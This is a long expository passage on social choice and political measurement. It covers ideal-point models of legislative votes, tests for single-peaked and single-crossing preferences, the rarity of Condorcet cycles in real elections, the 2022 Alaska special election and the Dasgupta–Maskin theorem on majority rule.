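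Recent votes fit better. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, studied 1,225 votes in the House of Representatives of 2023–25, leaving out lopsided ones. A standard Bayesian model with two dimensions classified 94% of individual votes correctly and made 84% fewer errors than the crude rule. The second dimension mattered little, since members' positions varied about four times as much on the first.

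Party unity in the Senate has reached record levels. Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports 616 Senate votes in 2025 in which most Republicans opposed most Democrats. Republicans were unanimous in 429 of them and Democrats in 416. Any line with the two parties at opposite ends classifies a pure party-line vote perfectly, whatever the order of members within each party. More such votes therefore improve the fit but add little information about individual members.

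A good overall fit can also hide large errors for particular members. According to *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012), a model with a single ordering of members fitted 98% of House votes in 2009–10, but only 80% of the votes cast by Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who consistently opposed military action abroad.

Researchers disagree about whether one or two dimensions are enough. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) describes a rival analysis that usually found at least five. Adding dimensions always improves the fit, and with m − 1 dimensions any set of rankings of m options is Euclidean. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on how much improvement a researcher thinks justifies adding another.

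### Parties, agendas and hidden cycles

Votes may look one-dimensional even if opinions are not. Suppose two parties disagree about taxes, and each is evenly split on drug policy. If the majority party's leaders allow votes only on taxes, one dimension will classify every vote, and the disagreement over drugs will not show up in the votes. In the House, the majority has considerable power to do this through the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members can vote on. The House Rules Committee Democrats (2025), who have a partisan interest in the matter, complain in a staff report that Republicans block amendments "time after time".

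Party discipline raises a related problem. A member who often votes against her party usually votes with the other party, so the model places her closer to it. This alone could make moderates appear less loyal. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) tested this with positions that do not depend on roll calls alone, and still found that more moderate members broke with their party more often. This suggests that the scores measure more than loyalty, but it does not show that members' opinions on all issues fit one line. Everson and colleagues regard the balance between ideology and conflict between the parties as unresolved.

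Roll calls can also hide a majority cycle. Suppose a legislature consists of three equal blocs with Condorcet's rankings, abc, bca and cab. In its first vote a beats b, and in its second c beats a. If we line up the blocs in the order 1, 3, 2, each vote divides the line at one point, so one dimension classifies every vote correctly. The legislature never votes on b against c, where the middle bloc would have opposed the other two.

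Even if the third vote were held, the model would still appear to fit well. It would misclassify only one bloc in one of the three votes, so it would get 89% of individual votes right and remove two thirds of the crude rule's errors. Both figures are slightly better than Voteview's for the whole history of Congress, so a high classification rate cannot rule out cycles.

A perfect fit would be stronger evidence, but only about the pairs of options that came to a vote. If members voted sincerely, it would mean that their preferences on those pairs are single-crossing. To apply Rothstein's theorem to pairs that never came to a vote, we have to assume that members would have divided along the same line on those too.

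### The extremes against the middle

If members vote sincerely for the nearer of two outcomes on a line, everyone on the same side of the cut point votes the same way, so the two ends can never vote together against the middle. But in January 2019 most Democrats and three moderate Republicans voted for new House rules, while most Republicans and three Democrats voted against them. Those three Democrats included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who are among the most liberal members. In standard models, voting with the other party in this way counts as evidence that a member is moderate.

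*Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) shows how badly this can distort the estimates. In the House of 2021–23, a standard Bayesian model ranked the six members of the "Squad", a group of outspoken progressives that includes Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal. Fowler and Lewis used a model that allows for protest votes, in which a member of the majority party votes against a proposal she prefers to the status quo. The model allows such votes only when at least 90% of her party votes in favour, and it estimates a separate probability of protest for each member. It ranked all six Squad members among the seven most liberal.

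In 20 of 21 Congresses, these estimates also correlated more strongly than the standard ones with an outside measure, scores based on campaign donations. Protest votes have made up fewer than one in 500 individual votes since the late 19th century, and Fowler and Lewis found only two cases in which they changed a result. A tiny share of votes can thus greatly change the estimated order of members without changing the overall fit much.

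This problem is worse in the British House of Commons, where government and opposition vote almost as blocs, so the few rebels largely determine the estimated order within each party. Arthur Spirling and Iain McLean showed in 2007 that a method closely related to NOMINATE therefore produces misleading orders. Left-wing Labour MPs who thought Tony Blair's government too right-wing voted against it alongside the Conservatives, so the method placed them closer to the Conservatives than it placed loyal Labour MPs.

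In *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, Lei and Rodriguez (2023) give each vote one yea position with a nay position on either side, so a member can oppose a bill because it goes too far or because it does not go far enough. Their model scored better than the standard Bayesian one in every House from 1987 to 2022, on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. But a more radical bill is usually not available. A member who wants more but votes down a modest reform is either protesting or really prefers the status quo to a half measure. In the second case her preferences have a valley and are not single-peaked. We cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies.

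Some of these alliances may instead reflect a second dimension. Lee and colleagues found that resolutions to withdraw US forces from Syria and Somalia drew support mainly from the Squad and the Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans. Their model places bills and members on the same plane, and they interpret its second dimension as outsiders against the establishment. The model fitted the recorded votes as well as the standard Bayesian model did but was worse at predicting votes the researchers had held back, so the evidence for this particular map is not strong.

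Fowler and Lewis report that adding dimensions to a standard model does not reproduce their estimates, while *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) finds that a second dimension can partly account for protest votes. The war resolutions seem the most likely to reflect a real second dimension, because both extremes voted for the same policy. In the vote on the House rules, by contrast, the two extremes probably opposed the same proposal for opposite reasons.

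### Do citizens' opinions fit the line?

Researchers can apply the same models to surveys by treating each policy question as a roll call. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse introduced the term "constraint" for how strongly people's views on different issues correlate. He concluded that most Americans did not organize their opinions along a single liberal-conservative dimension.

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) challenged this view in *Moderates*. Their model assigns survey respondents to three types:

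- "Downsians", named after the economist Anthony Downs, have a position on one line, and their answers follow the same kind of formula as votes in the Bayesian model of Congress.
- "Conversians" have real opinions that do not fit the line. Each question has its own probability of a yes, which is the same for every Conversian.
- "Inattentives" answer yes or no at random.

The model classified 73% of respondents as Downsians. Fowler and colleagues concluded that most people in the middle of the line hold centrist views on individual issues, and that these moderates are especially likely to switch their votes in response to the candidates.

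In a reply also called *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argued that the model finds too many Downsians because it lets them take any position along a line but assigns all Conversians to a single point. Suppose some voters are liberal on economic questions and conservative on social ones, and others are the reverse. Neither group fits the line, but the Conversian category can represent only one of them. The model tends to label the other group as Downsians near the middle, so it counts people with strong but mixed opinions as moderates.

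Broockman and Lauderdale tested this by simulating 15,000 respondents who answered 75 questions, five in each of 15 policy areas. For a third of the respondents, views in one area were unrelated to views in any other. The model still classified about three quarters of this group as Downsians. They also generated data with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys but no distinct types of respondent. The model found about as many Downsians as before, so the 73% figure is poor evidence that most people belong to such a type.

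Fowler and colleagues had checked a two-dimensional version of their model. It classified even more people as ideological, which they took as a sign that their original estimate might be too low. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that a two-dimensional model can fit even more patterns of answers than a one-dimensional model, so the number would rise even if the original estimate was not too low.

Other studies found a much smaller role for the line. David Broockman found in 2016 that one dimension explained about 30% of the variation in people's answers. In 2018 Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan used surveys that asked the same people the same questions more than once, and estimated that ideology accounted for about 25% of the variation that was stable over time. These figures do not directly contradict the 73%, which is a share of people rather than of variation, but they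 make it risky to infer someone's view on an issue from her overall position. Broockman also found that on a typical issue only 18% of voters wanted a policy more moderate than either party's, and that people with mixed views were no more likely to want such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives.

Yes-or-no questions cannot settle the dispute, because someone who supports a tax rise may want a small one or an enormous one. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering a range of policies on each issue, including moderate ones, and asking the same people again later. An answer that departs from a person's general ideology is more likely to be a real opinion, rather than noise, if the person repeats it. Classifying individuals this way would require repeated answers on many issues, and Broockman and Lauderdale know of no existing survey that provides them.

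## Rankings from real elections: how close to single-peaked

Voters in ranked-ballot elections compare several candidates, so researchers can test the ballots directly for single-peaked preferences instead of estimating a hidden line from yes-or-no votes. The ballots in a real election almost never all fit a single axis, but majority cycles are very rare in the elections researchers have studied.

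### Building an axis from the ends

Nine options can form 181,440 different axes, counting an axis and its mirror image as one, and twelve can form about 240 million. They don't all need to be tried, because a voter with single-peaked preferences always ranks one end of the axis last. In *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk (2008) used this fact to design a fast algorithm, whose running time is proportional to the number of voters multiplied by the number of options. Elkind and colleagues illustrate a simplified version with three voters, who rank five options as edbca, edcba and decab.

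1. Options a and b are each last for somebody, so they go at the two ends.
2. Of the remaining options, all three voters rank c lowest, so c goes next to a or next to b. The first voter settles which. She prefers both e and b to c, so c cannot lie between them, and it must go next to a.
3. Only d and e are left. Every voter ranks both of them above everything else, so either order works.

The profile is therefore single-peaked on both the axis a, c, d, e, b and the axis a, c, e, d, b. In general, if all voters have the same k best options, in any order, we can reverse the stretch of the axis containing those options and the profile stays single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give an example with nine options and 16 possible axes, counting mirror images separately. So a set of ballots can be single-peaked without determining a unique left-to-right order.

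### Patterns that rule out an axis

Suppose a fourth voter ranks the options abedc. Options a, b and c are now each last for somebody, and an axis has only two ends, so no axis fits all four voters. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that every profile that is not single-peaked contains at least one of two patterns:

- Among some three options, each is last for at least one voter.
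- One voter ranks a and d above b, and b above c. Another ranks c and d above b, and b above a.

In the second pattern, one voter ranks a last of the four and the other ranks c last, so a and c must be at the ends. If b is next to a, it lies between a and d, and the first voter likes it less than either. If b is next to c, it lies between d and c, and the second voter likes it less than either. Two or three rankings are therefore enough to prove that a file of thousands of rankings is not single-peaked.

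The second pattern could easily arise in politics, for example if voters at opposite ends agree that one centrist candidate is more honest than another. It cannot produce a majority cycle by itself, because a cycle needs at least three voters.

### Lining up the voters

To test for single-crossing preferences, we order the voters instead of the options. The distance between two voters is the number of pairs of options on which they disagree. In a single-crossing order, the ranking of each pair switches at most once along the line of voters. So if voter 2 stands between voters 1 and 3, the distance from 1 to 3 is the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3.

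Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks two voters with different rankings and measures everyone else's distance from both. These distances determine each voter's position on a single-crossing line, if one exists. In the example, voters 1 and 2 are 1 apart, voters 2 and 3 are 2 apart, and voters 1 and 3 are 3 apart, so voter 2 is between the other two. Voter 4 is 6 from voter 1 and 7 from voter 2, so she is on the far side of voter 1 and the line is 4, 1, 2, 3.

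The last step is to check that distances add up along the whole line. Voters 4 and 3 should be 6 + 3 = 9 apart, but they are only 7 apart. The pair a and b causes the difference, because the voters at the two ends prefer a and the two in the middle prefer b.

Single-crossing also has two forbidden patterns. In one, four voters take all four possible combinations of sides on two pairs of options. This is impossible on a single-crossing line, because two switching points divide it into at most three parts. In the other, each of three voters is alone against the other two on a different pair of options. The earlier rankings abcd, bcda and cbad are not single-crossing because they contain this second pattern.

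Euclidean preferences are harder to characterise. Chen and colleagues proved in 2017 that no finite list of forbidden patterns characterises the profiles that fit positions on a line, although a computer can quickly check whether a given profile does. Checking whether a profile fits positions on a plane is NP-hard.

### How far from single-peaked

Large sets of real rankings are almost never exactly single-peaked, so researchers measure how much they would have to change a profile to make it so. They can count the voters or options they would have to delete, or the swaps they would have to make between neighbouring options in voters' rankings. They can also divide the voters into groups and give each group its own axis.

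In the example with four voters, deleting either voter 4 or option a is enough to make the profile single-peaked. If we delete nothing and keep the axis a, c, d, e, b, voter 4's ballot needs four swaps, which move a from first place to last. But if voter 3 swaps her two lowest options, changing decab to decba, all four rankings are single-peaked on a different axis, a, b, e, d, c. The swap distance is therefore 1, even though voter 4's ballot was the one that seemed out of place. The same swap also makes the profile single-crossing.

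Finding the cheapest repair means considering many axes at once, which is often hard.

| Measure | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest voters deleted | NP-hard | fast |
| Fewest options deleted | fast | NP-hard |
| Fewest swaps | NP-hard | NP-hard |

It is easy to find the fewest options to delete to make rankings single-peaked, or the fewest voters to delete to make them single-crossing. In both cases, we delete the things that the structure puts in order. Dividing the voters between two axes is also fast, but dividing them among three or more is NP-hard.

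The problem of posting guards at street corners, which we used to show that choosing library sites is hard, also shows that deleting as few voters as possible is hard. We create one voter for each corner and three options for each street. All the voters rank the streets in the same order. On the three options for a given street, the voters at its two ends hold two different rankings from Condorcet's cycle, and everyone else holds the third. To remove this conflict, we must delete either one of the two end voters or everyone else. In a large town, deleting as few voters as possible therefore amounts to posting as few guards as possible.

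If the researcher knows the axis, all these measures are fast to compute. For example, she can delete every voter whose ranking doesn't fit it. If she doesn't know the axis, a fast algorithm can still make the rankings single-peaked by deleting at most twice as many voters as necessary.

Another approach merges options that every voter ranks consecutively. If a town has three designs for each library site, and residents care about the site first, their rankings may be single-peaked over sites but not over designs. A computer can quickly find how large the merged groups must be to make the rankings single-peaked.

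### Two Irish constituencies

Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, tested ballots from the 2002 Irish general election. They mainly used ballots that ranked every candidate (3,800 of 29,989 in Dublin West and 3,662 of 43,942 in Dublin North). Their program searched for the axis that fitted the most voters, which is the same as deleting the fewest. It built axes from the ends inwards and abandoned any that could no longer beat the best one so far. The problem is NP-hard, but the program took less than three seconds for each constituency.

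| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Voters who fit the best axis | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Voters who fit the best pair of axes found | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| The same, ignoring one candidate per voter | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| The same, ignoring two candidates per voter | 99.7% | 93.8% |

Giving different groups of voters their own axes hardly helps. Covering every voter would take at least 35 axes in Dublin West and at least 262 in Dublin North. The program's solutions used 447 and 1,452 axes, respectively.

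These ballots are far from single-peaked, but they are not random. An axis with nine candidates allows 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings, or 0.07%. The best axis in Dublin West therefore fitted about 40 times as many voters as a typical axis would if voters had ranked the candidates at random. In Dublin North the ratio is about 900. Some ballots may fail to fit because people who number every candidate may not think hard about the lowest places. When Sui and colleagues included incomplete ballots, the best axis fitted 6% of voters in Dublin West and 6.5% in Dublin North, which is a small improvement given that short ballots are much easier to fit.

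The figures for two axes are less impressive than they look, because the two-dimensional condition described earlier is weak. It restricts a voter's ranking only when one candidate lies between her favourite and another on both axes. Suppose we place nine candidates on a plane in two rows that slope downwards from left to right. The first row has five candidates, and the second has four and lies entirely above and to the right of the first. A voter fits if her preferences fall away on both sides of her favourite within her favourite's row, and she can rank the other row in any order. This arrangement allows 22% of all possible rankings, compared with 0.07% for one axis.

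So a fit of 65.7% on two axes is less remarkable, relative to chance, than a fit of 2.9% on one. Fitting two axes also does not prevent majority cycles. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker two-axis assumption has less predictive power, and that data from two constituencies are only a start.

### Rankings from sport, music and statistics

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) assembled 7,582 contests, most of which do not involve human voters. In their Formula 1 data, for example, a "voter" may be a race that ranks the drivers by finishing time. In other data sets, it is a week of tennis rankings, a day of Spotify charts or a measure of the quality of life in cities. To compare the sources, they drew 500 samples from each of twelve data sets, each sample with 15 options and 30 rankings.

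Only 1.3% of the samples were single-peaked and 2.3% were single-crossing. Of the 79 single-peaked samples, 77 came from weekly rankings of mixed martial arts fighters, which change so little that all 30 rankings typically agreed on 89% of the pairs. These samples are rather uninteresting because the restriction is meant to prevent majority cycles when voters disagree, and here the rankings were nearly unanimous.

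Most samples were also far from single-peaked. For about half of them, Boehmer and Schaar had to delete nearly ten of the 15 options, or about 23 of the 30 rankings, to make them single-peaked. But value-restricted samples were quite common. Of two earlier studies that they cite, one found no sign of single-peakedness in the American Psychological Association's five-candidate presidential elections, and the other found it in 0.03% of contests among three or four films, based on Netflix data.

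Two camps with exactly opposite rankings would satisfy both restrictions, however deep their disagreement. But *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) compares elections with extreme cases such as this one and finds that real elections rarely come close to it.

Despite the poor fit, 86% of Boehmer and Schaar's samples had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had an option that tied with some rivals but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, so there must have been a cycle. The city data had the lowest share of Condorcet winners, at 37%. Its rankings come from measures of city life, and there is no reason to expect them to behave like citizens' rankings, since the measures can conflict. Large cities, for example, tend to have both good access to healthcare and bad air.

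### Cycles in 253 national elections

The best evidence on how often electorates produce cycles comes from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. About 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treated equal ratings as indifference, and counted the pairwise majorities as if each country were a single district.

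They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential ones. The exception was Peru in 2011. When they weighted the Peruvian respondents to correct for groups the survey under-represented, the cycle disappeared and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner.

A sample might miss a cycle that exists in the electorate, so Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times at random from its own respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample produced a cycle. The highest shares of redrawn samples with a cycle were 18% for Peru's 2011 parliamentary election and 11% for Iceland's in 2003. Weighting reduced Peru's rate to zero but raised the rate for Croatia's 2007 election to 11%.

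Cycles below the winner were almost as rare. The elections contained about 8,100 sets of three parties or candidates, and only five of these formed a cycle, including the one in Peru. If every ranking were equally likely, about 9% of such sets would form a cycle in a large electorate, or about 700 here.

The data are limited because they are ratings rather than ballots, and because many respondents gave several parties the same score. Barbaro and Kurella broke these ties by adding a small random number to every rating, and repeated this 10,000 times for each election. Only four elections then had cycles in more than 5% of the trials. They also placed unrated parties last, which could exaggerate agreement about obscure parties, but giving those parties their median rating instead made no real difference. Other researchers have reported probable cycles in two national elections, Denmark's in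 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016.

### A winner by which majority?

Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, used the same series of surveys and seem at first to contradict this. They ruled out a Condorcet winner in 113 of 196 surveys. The published version finds a Condorcet winner in 13.8% of surveys and gives 42.3% as the upper bound.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies treat indifferent voters. Barbaro and Kurella ignore them, so a party beats a rival if more people prefer it than prefer the rival. Desai and Kalandrakis include them in the total, so a party wins only if more than half of the electorate strictly prefers it.

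In the Dutch election of 2017, 342 of 938 respondents preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD, 327 preferred the VVD, and 269 were indifferent. D66 wins by Barbaro and Kurella's count but falls well short of the stricter standard, because only 36% of respondents prefer it. The VVD does not defeat D66 under that standard either, so both could belong to the core of undefeated parties.

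Desai and Kalandrakis also tested for core parties, and every survey had at least one party that might be in the core. The two studies therefore disagree about how often one party has a clear majority over each of its rivals, but not about cycles. A party can lack such a majority because many people are indifferent, which is a much milder problem than a majority cycle.

### Why partial agreement is usually enough

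In 1969 the American political scientist Richard Niemi showed that a cycle becomes less likely as more voters' rankings fit a common axis, even if not all of them do. To see why, suppose there are three options, a, b and c, with b in the middle of the axis. A share s of the voters choose at random among the four rankings that fit (abc, bac, bca and cba). The others choose at random between acb and cab, which put b last.

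With three voters, the chance of a cycle is 3s²(1 − s)/8. If s is two thirds, all six rankings are equally likely and the chance is 5.6%. If s is 90%, it is 3.0%.

The probability of a cycle falls much further in a large electorate. As shown earlier by cancelling opposite rankings, a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a requires more voters with cab than with its reverse, bac. The opposite cycle requires more with acb than with bca. When s is above two thirds, each ranking that fits is more common on average than each one that does not. Random variation is less likely to overturn this as the number of voters grows, so the probability of a cycle approaches zero.

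This is not guaranteed, because real voters do not choose at random among the rankings that fit. Suppose 49 voters rank the options abc, 48 rank them bca and four rank them cab. All but the last four fit the axis, yet a beats b by 53 to 48, b beats c by 97 to 4, and c beats a by 52 to 49. Four voters are enough to create a cycle here because the two large blocs are almost equal and nobody holds the opposite ranking, bac, which would cancel theirs.

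The Dutch election was further from a cycle than its narrow majorities might suggest. The VVD led the green party GroenLinks by only 376 to 368, and D66 led both by small margins. A cycle could have arisen if GroenLinks had overtaken the VVD and the VVD had overtaken D66. But only about 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, the one ranking that helps with both changes. Most other respondents who would help with one change would hinder the other or not affect it. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over these three parties, with D66 in the middle, and fewer than 20% ranked D66 last.

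Barbaro and Kurella report that centrist parties are generally less likely to be ranked last than the parties on either side of them. They also found that respondents gave lower ratings to parties farther from them on a left-right scale. Their model accounts for 83% of the variation in ratings, which they describe as a very good fit, but that figure includes general differences between respondents and between elections. Ideological distance alone accounts for about 51%, so voters' rankings could still often depart from the left-right order.

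Almost every complete ballot can therefore fail the test while the majority relation remains transitive. Nine candidates form 84 sets of three, and a ballot fails if it ranks the middle candidate last in any one of them. A cycle requires the failures in some set of three to be common and lopsided enough that many remain after opposite rankings cancel.

Majority rule can avoid cycles even when preferences are not close to one-dimensional. Barbaro and Kurella found three dimensions behind the ratings in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. McKelvey's theorem about cycles in several dimensions concerns all the points in a space, but voters choose among a handful of parties. Desai and Kalandrakis point out that one party can beat all the others even if some imaginary party would beat it. In the example of the three villages, if the clinic can go only in one of the villages or at (3, 3), then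 (3, 3) beats each village by two votes to one. It loses only if somebody can propose a new site, such as (6, 6).

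## Electing by pairwise majority: a way out of Arrow's theorem

One candidate almost always beats every rival head to head, so an election could choose that candidate. The economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen argued for this in a 2016 New York Times article, "How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump". The proposal also offers a way out of Arrow's theorem, because pairwise majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions except when the voters' rankings lead to cycles or ties.

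### The Alaska special election

In August 2022 Alaska filled its only seat in the US House of Representatives by instant runoff, known in Britain as the alternative vote. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin, who was to the right of Begich.

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
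|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first choices, so he was eliminated and his ballots went to his voters' second choices. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner. According to *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022), voters preferred him to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. These figures are based on the assumption that a voter prefers any candidate she lists to any she leaves off.

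Foley and Maskin argue in *Condorcet Voting* (2025) that such a candidate should win, because a majority prefers him to each alternative and he is usually a compromise between two camps. They add that a third candidate should not decide a contest between two others, as Palin did, since Begich would have won if she had not stood.

Other voting reforms might not have elected Begich. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) uses the ballots to estimate the results under two of them. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, in which voters tick every candidate they find acceptable. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to a head-to-head count.

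### Arrow's conditions on a Condorcet domain

Suppose we give up Arrow's unrestricted domain and let voters hold only rankings from a Condorcet domain, such as the single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis. If the number of voters is odd and at least three, pairwise majority voting meets his other four conditions:

- Social ordering: the domain rules out cycles and the odd number rules out ties, so the majority relation is a ranking.
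- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, x wins that vote unanimously.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the vote between x and y counts only which of the two each voter prefers.
- Nondictatorship: for any voter, we can give her one ranking from the domain and everyone else a different one. She is then outnumbered on every pair where the two rankings differ. The only exception is a domain with a single ranking, where nobody ever disagrees.

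With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority relation intransitive. Le Breton and Weymark avoid this on a single-peaked domain by adding Moulin's phantom voters. For ten real voters, we add nine phantoms with single-peaked rankings on the same axis. The total is then odd, and weak Pareto still holds because ten unanimous voters outnumber nine phantoms.

### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

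Other voting rules might meet similar conditions on even more domains. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, proved that essentially none does. They consider rules that choose a winner from any set of available options, and say that a rule "works well" on a domain if it meets five conditions there:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y when x is available.
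- Anonymity: the rule treats all voters alike.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Independence: if x wins and a losing option drops out, x still wins. This version comes from John Nash and differs slightly from Arrow's.
- Generic decisiveness: the rule picks exactly one winner, except in rare cases such as exact ties.

To make the last condition precise, Dasgupta and Maskin treat the electorate as so large that only the shares of voters matter. They allow each rule a finite number of ratios between the two sides of a pairwise contest at which it need not pick a single winner. For majority rule, the only such ratio is 1, an even split. Because they allow this exception, they don't need the usual assumption that the number of voters is odd.

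No rule works well on the set of all rankings. Majority rule works well exactly on the value-restricted domains. The theorem then compares it with any other rule:

1. If the other rule works well on a domain, so does majority rule.
2. If the other rule ever picks a different winner on a domain where majority rule works well, exceptional ratios aside, then there is a domain on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

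The Borda count can violate independence even on a domain with only two rankings. Three voters rank the options xyz and two rank them yzx. With two points for a first place and one for a second, y has seven points, x six and z two, so y wins. If z drops out, x beats y by three votes to two. Majority rule chooses x with or without z. In general, the Borda count works well only if, for every three options, all voters agree on which is best, which is worst or which is in the middle. That allows at most two rankings of any three options, while value restriction allows up to four.

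To prove the first part, suppose a rule works well on a domain containing all three of Condorcet's rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy. Divide the voters into 11 equal blocs, with everyone in a bloc sharing the same ranking. (The actual proof uses a number of blocs that avoids the rule's exceptional ratios.) Since the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, the result of a contest between two options depends only on how many blocs prefer each. Suppose an option preferred by one bloc loses to an option preferred by the other ten.

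Suppose that ten blocs beat one when there are two options. Let one bloc rank three options xyz, one yzx and nine zxy. Option x cannot win, because it would still have to win without y, and only one bloc prefers x to z. Option y cannot win either, because only one bloc prefers y to x. So z wins, and it must still win without x, which means that nine blocs beat two. Now switch one bloc from zxy to yzx. The same reasoning shows that eight blocs beat three. Repeating this step eventually shows that one bloc beats ten, which contradicts the assumption. If we assume instead that one bloc beats ten, similar steps also lead to a contradiction. Therefore, no rule can work well on a domain where majority rule cycles.

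For the second part, suppose that a rule chooses y over x although 60% of voters prefer x. Let 40% of voters rank three options zyx, 20% zxy and 40% xzy, which cannot produce a cycle. Everyone prefers z to y, so y cannot win. If x won, it would also have to beat y once z dropped out, but the rule chooses y over x when 40% prefer y. So z wins, and it must also beat x when only those two are available. The rule therefore chooses the option that 60% prefer between z and x, but the option that 40% prefer between y and x, so it does not treat all options alike.

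The theorem does not determine how to handle a cycle. A rule that follows majority rule when there is no cycle, and does something else when there is one, works well on just as many domains as majority rule.

### Do the conditions favour majority rule?

The result depends on all five conditions, as Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge. Without anonymity, a dictatorship works on every domain. Without neutrality, the most robust rule keeps to a fixed order of precedence unless voters unanimously reject it. Without decisiveness, a two-thirds rule does as well as majority rule. Without Pareto, a rule that follows the minority also does as well as majority rule.

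Independence matters most when comparing majority rule with the Borda count, which meets the other four conditions on every domain. In the five-voter example, the two voters who prefer y to x place z in between, while the three who prefer x rank y directly below it. A defender of the Borda count could argue that the two probably care more about the choice between x and y, and that the rule is right to take this into account. But a group that prefers y could then nominate z just to make y win.

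Maskin has since moved somewhat closer to the defenders' position. In an abstract for a talk, *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, he calls Arrow's independence condition "unjustifiably stringent", partly because it prevents a voting rule from reflecting how strongly voters feel. He proposes a weaker condition that still prevents spoilers. Foley and Maskin note that the Borda count satisfies a weaker version of independence, and they base their case against the Borda count mainly on strategic voting.

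The theorem also does not depend on how likely each domain is or how often a rule fails on it. A rule fails on a domain whether it violates independence in one profile out of a million or in half of them.

### Economic choices where the impossibility returns

On many domains no rule meets Arrow's remaining conditions. In *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979) proved this for choices about three or more public goods, when everyone wants more of each good and nobody ranks a mixture of two options below both. Le Breton and Weymark sketch a proof for two goods.

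Suppose a town is choosing among three budgets for parks and schools. The first spends $1 million on parks and $6 million on schools, the second spends $2 million and $3 million, and the third spends $6 million and $1 million. No budget spends more on both than another does, and residents could reasonably rank the three in any order. Someone who wants a balance may put the second budget first, while someone who mostly wants a larger total will put it last.

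Arrow's theorem therefore applies to these three budgets, so any rule that meets weak Pareto and independence has a dictator over them. Suppose residents can also rank another three budgets in any order, and two of these are in the first set. The same person must dictate both sets, because two people cannot both dictate the choice between the two shared budgets. Chains of such sets link all the pairs of budgets on which residents can disagree, so one person dictates all of those pairs. Everyone agrees on the remaining pairs, and by weak Pareto the group ranks them the same way.

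This argument does not apply to the single-peaked domain, because no voter ranks the middle one of three options last. But in 1984 Kim Border proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds when voters rank all the points on a plane by distance. We saw earlier that majority rule cycles in this case, and Border's result means that no other rule for ranking the points meets Arrow's conditions either.

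Small changes in the domain can matter. If there are two public goods and each voter would always trade one for the other at her own constant rate, the group can adopt the preferences of the voter with the median rate. This doesn't work with three goods. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, found a different way out of Arrow's theorem by allowing lotteries as outcomes and not requiring the group's preferences to be transitive. Voters may rank the options themselves in any way, but their preferences over lotteries must have a particular form.

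### Ballots that break the pattern

Election officials cannot reject a ballot because it isn't single-peaked. In Alaska, 4.4% of voters ranked Palin and Peltola above Begich, the candidate in the middle. These ballots did not cause a cycle, but strategic voters could have caused one. If 18,800 of the 47,407 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had put Palin second instead, Palin would have beaten Begich, while Begich would still have beaten Peltola and Peltola would still have beaten Palin.

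Pairwise majority therefore needs a further rule for cycles, and a bad one can reward such voters. Duncan Black suggested using the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin calculate that if 12% of Alaska's voters had moved Begich from second place to last in this way, Black's method would have elected Peltola, their favourite.

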